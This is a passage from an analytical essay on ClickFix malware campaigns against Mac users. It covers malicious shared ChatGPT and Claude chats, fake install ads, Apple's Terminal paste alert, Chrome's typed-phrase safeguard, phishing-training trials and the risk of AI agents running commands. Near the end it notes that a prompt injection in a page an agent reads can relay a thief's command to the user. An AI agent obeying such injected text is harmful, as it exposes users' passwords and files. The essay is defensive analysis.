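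This approach has some merit. Honest installers and thieves both use commands that download and run a program, so the text alone often doesn't show whether a command is safe. Programmers often copy commands from websites, and if they saw an alert each time, they would soon dismiss it without reading it. People who rarely open Terminal see the alert seldom enough to notice it, and they are also less able to understand the command. There may be more of these people than before. In March, 9to5Mac (2026) wrote that the MacBook Neo had brought many newcomers to the Mac, and that some had been tricked into pasting commands with unintended results.

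A user can still override the alert by clicking "Paste Anyway". Apple advises doing so only if they are certain what the command does and where it came from. Beginners can rarely be certain what a command does, and they may think that knowing it came from ChatGPT is enough to establish its source, which is the mistake that malicious shared chats exploit. The alert makes these users pause, but it leaves the decision to them, and they were relying on the assistant because they couldn't judge the command themselves.

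Assistants can also make the alert less useful by suggesting harmless commands that trigger it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the commands that trigger the alert is malicious. The other 999 alerts are false alarms, and each user who clicks "Paste Anyway" and gets their disk space back has a reason to take the next alert less seriously. An assistant that recommended System Settings instead would cause fewer false alarms.

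Apple has separate alerts for known malware, headed "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked" and "Malicious Script Blocked". These do depend on what the command or script contains and, according to MacRumors, have no "Paste Anyway" button. Someone who thinks Apple has made a mistake can report it. These alerts protect even a completely deferential user, but only after Apple has learned about the malware, and attackers like those Trend Micro followed keep moving to new websites.

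Other security companies might recognise some attacks sooner than Apple. Wardle (2026), in *No Paste for You!*, found that macOS gives Apple's malware protection the contents of each paste and identifies the source and destination programs. Apple doesn't let other companies' tools receive this information. Wardle has an interest in the matter, having added similar protection to the free security tool BlockBlock a month before Apple's alert appeared, but reports that BlockBlock has already caught brand-new malware.

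### Whether the alert works

Apple doesn't appear to have published how many people see the alert, how many click "Paste Anyway" or whether infections have fallen. The protection has worked in individual cases. *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* (Chris, 2026) describes a fake HBO Max advertisement that led Mac users to a malicious page, where Apple's protection blocked the command.

In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *Atomic Stealer MacOS ClickFix Attack Bypasses Apple Security Warnings* reported that a campaign found by the security company Jamf had changed how it got victims to run the malware, apparently in direct response to Apple's update. Attackers would have little reason to change a method that still worked as well as before. But the timing is the main evidence that the update prompted the change, and the change doesn't show how many people the alert had protected.

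Other attackers kept using Terminal. Microsoft described one such campaign in August, and in October Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads*, reported that fake Claude Code pages were still getting Mac users to run attackers' commands. Some victims may have had older versions of macOS, and others may have clicked "Paste Anyway". Many people who want Claude Code are also programmers, and Apple has chosen not to interrupt programmers with the paste warning.

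Apple could learn more by randomly showing people different versions of the alert. The better version would lead fewer people to paste commands later found to be malicious, without deterring many more from pasting safe ones.

### Typing a phrase instead of clicking a button

Web browsers had a similar safeguard years earlier. Chrome's developer tools include a console where programmers can run code on the page they are viewing. Scammers persuade people to paste code there by promising hidden features or a way to hack into a website, and the code takes over the victim's account. Google's *What are self-XSS attacks?* explains that Chrome blocks the paste if the user has fewer than five commands in their console history. To continue, the user has to type "allow pasting".

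Over a decade ago, a contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker suggested something similar for Firefox but wasn't sure how a browser could tell who was using the console for the first time. One way is to count past commands, as Chrome does. Apple takes a similar approach by considering how often someone uses Terminal.

Typing a phrase takes longer than clicking a button, and it isn't how people dismiss most boxes. The research on how habits carry over from notifications to warnings suggests that using a different action should help. Google thinks the extra effort makes people more likely to read the warning, but it gives no measurements and invites websites to help it collect some.

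A scammer can tell the victim to type "allow pasting" because it sounds like an ordinary setting. A phrase such as "a stranger told me to paste this" might be harder to explain away.

Chrome's safeguard also turns off permanently once someone has typed the phrase. This spares programmers the frustration of repeated warnings, but a beginner who types the phrase once for a good reason gets no warning when a scammer contacts them a year later.

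### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done

Companies that host shared chats can label them as the work of users. Kaspersky found that ChatGPT labelled a malicious guide as a copy of a conversation with an anonymous user. The fake outage notice on ChatGPT's site gave a subtler clue. It had buttons marked "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", which a real outage notice wouldn't have (Maharaj, 2026, *LLMShare*). A visitor would have to know what these buttons meant and think about why they were there.

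A misleading label on a shared chat could do harm. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) found a shared Claude chat that contained erotica and was labelled "shared by Anthropic". The same label on a malicious installation guide would help the attacker by making the guide look official. A plain warning next to any command, such as "A member of the public published this page. Anthropic has not checked it", would be better, though people can learn to ignore warnings.

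Keeping shared chats out of search results would make them harder to find by accident. In August 2025, OpenAI ended a feature that let Google list users' conversations, according to Morris (2025). It did this in response to privacy complaints, not to stop malware, and four months later Huntress still found malicious ChatGPT conversations near the top of Google's results. Anthropic told Fortune that it doesn't give search engines lists of shared chats, yet many Claude chats appeared on Google. A search engine can find a chat through a link posted on a public page, and an attacker who buys an advertisement doesn't need the chat to be listed.

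OpenAI and Anthropic have removed malicious pages, including the custom GPT that led to a fake CAPTCHA and the Claude chats that Trend Micro reported. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says anyone can report a shared chat without signing in. Anthropic told Trend Micro that it was adding more protections against abuse of shared chats, but Trend Micro doesn't describe them.

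Pages tend to be removed after some people have already seen them. In May, Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* found that the advertisements for one campaign seemed to have stopped, but the chats were still online. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* also described a paid advertisement for a fake guide on Claude's site. That attack may have begun before Anthropic introduced its new protections, so it isn't good evidence that they failed.

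Trend Micro recommends that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain Terminal commands and receive visitors from paid advertisements. Looking for both is sensible because programmers share plenty of harmless commands but rarely pay to advertise them.

Companies could also host shared chats on a separate domain, so that a stranger's page no longer appeared under chatgpt.com or claude.ai. Employers could then block shared chats without blocking the assistant. This wouldn't be foolproof, since GitLab already publishes its users' pages on a separate domain and attackers used those pages too.

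Anthropic has also tried to limit the damage after malware infects a user's device. Password-stealing malware can copy a browser's logged-in session, which lets a thief into an account without a password or login code. Anthropic revoked stolen Claude sessions and removed saved payment methods from the affected accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access*. This reduces the loss from obeying a harmful instruction (L in the earlier formula) but doesn't protect the victim's other accounts.

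Google matters at least as much as the assistants' makers, because many victims reach the attacks through its search results. Maharaj says that in Push Security's data, four out of five ClickFix attacks reach people through search rather than email.

Google checks advertisers' identities and removes malicious advertisements that people report. 404 Media describes one that appeared in searches for Claude plugins. Google removed it and suspended the account, but the advertiser had already passed an identity check that requires legal documents.

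Checking an advertiser's identity is little use if the account is stolen. ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) reports on malicious ads that ran under the names of real businesses with no connection to programming. One, for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, contained leftover text about health products. The security company Cato Networks, which found the ads, suspects that attackers hijacked the accounts but can't prove it. Google might catch more of these ads by questioning sudden changes in what an account advertises, such as a nutrition company starting to promote software.

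Attackers also show their fake pages to some visitors and harmless pages to others, so a Google reviewer may see nothing wrong. They can't do this so easily with a shared chat, because Anthropic or OpenAI controls the page. When an advertisement links directly to a shared chat, Google should be able to read the same instructions as the victim.

### What training achieves

Employers often try to train their staff to recognise fraud. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually good test of this at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month during eight months of 2023. In four groups, people who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

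On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on the least successful email, while 30.8% clicked on the most successful, which was about a change to the vacation policy. Across all ten emails, the average click rate without training was about 14%. An attacker who wrote to 1,000 employees, and who may need only one click, could therefore expect about 140 clicks without training and about 120 with it.

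This understates what training did for those who received it, because only people who clicked saw a training page, and 44% of employees never clicked. But most of those who saw one paid it little attention. More than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions.

People who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had been given one but hadn't completed it. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself helped, because people who completed the non-interactive training showed no such improvement. That comparison supports their view, but people who finished the interactive exercise may have been more conscientious to begin with, since they had to answer every question to complete it.

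The centre's compulsory annual security course had no detectable benefit either. Employees who had completed it in the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which training worked no better than emails warning people about the consequences of failing again.

All of this concerns links in emails. A rule against pasting commands is simpler than the skill of recognising a fake email, so it might be easier to teach, but no comparable trial seems to have tested it.

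### When an agent runs the commands

Someone with an AI agent on their computer could ask it to free up disk space without opening Terminal. Apple's alert for pasted commands wouldn't help them, because they wouldn't paste anything, though Apple's block on known malicious scripts might. They would instead decide whether to approve the agent's proposed actions, and most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command.

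The agent may also need approval for far more commands than a person would paste. If one instruction in 100,000 is harmful, as in the earlier made-up example, someone who approves 50 commands runs a risk of about one in 2,000, even though each command is as safe as a single pasted one.

Agents have advantages over a beginner, however. An agent can often decode a web address that a thief has hidden in a string of random-looking characters, which a beginner can't do, and tedium won't stop it from looking up Apple's documentation. The thief would then have to deceive the agent as well as its user. But an agent reads many more web pages and files than its user does, and any of them could contain a prompt injection. If one succeeds, the thief's command reaches the user as a request from an agent they trust.

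Installing an agent can still involve pasting a command, and attackers exploit this. Even someone trying to follow Trend Micro's advice to use a package manager could have ended up with a malicious command, because the attackers in Cato's report also imitated the package manager Homebrew.

For agents, the most dependable protection is to limit what an approved command can do. If the agent can't read saved passwords, a careless approval can't give them away, and if the computer makes a backup first, the user can recover a deleted file. Anthropic's decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check also makes the user's attention less important, but the check has to detect the danger. A limit on access works even when neither the user nor the software detects a problem. But an agent with too little access can't do some of the jobs people want, including clearing out parts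 of a full disk.

### What each measure asks of the user, and who pays

| Measure | What the user has to do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's alert for pasted commands | Decide whether to trust the command | Apple, and people with sound commands who are interrupted |
| Apple's block on known malware | Nothing | Apple |
| Chrome's typed phrase | Read the warning and decide | Google, and beginners with a good reason to paste |
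| Labels on shared chats | Notice the label and understand it | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Removing malicious chats | Nothing, though reports help | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Screening advertisements | Nothing | Google, and honest advertisers who wait longer |
| Phishing training | Learn the warning signs and remember them | Employers |
| Limiting an agent's access | Accept that it can't do some jobs | The agent's maker, and users who lose features |

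Deferential users gain most from measures that work without any action by the user. However, Apple can block only malware it knows about, and OpenAI can remove only chats that someone has found. The alert for pasted commands covers attacks nobody has seen before, which is a good reason to keep it even if many people dismiss it.

Training requires the most from users and has the weakest results. One hour of training a year for everyone in the UC San Diego Health study would cost about $287,000 in staff time at the $14.50 an hour that Herley used. Medical staff usually earn more than that, so the true cost would be higher.

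The companies best placed to stop these attacks don't usually bear the losses. Google earns money from malicious advertisements until it catches them, while the victims lose their passwords and cryptocurrency. If Google had to compensate people robbed through its advertisements, it would have a stronger reason to check advertisements before running them. It could start by refusing those that lead to shared chats, which would cost it very little because hardly any honest business needs to advertise a shared chat.
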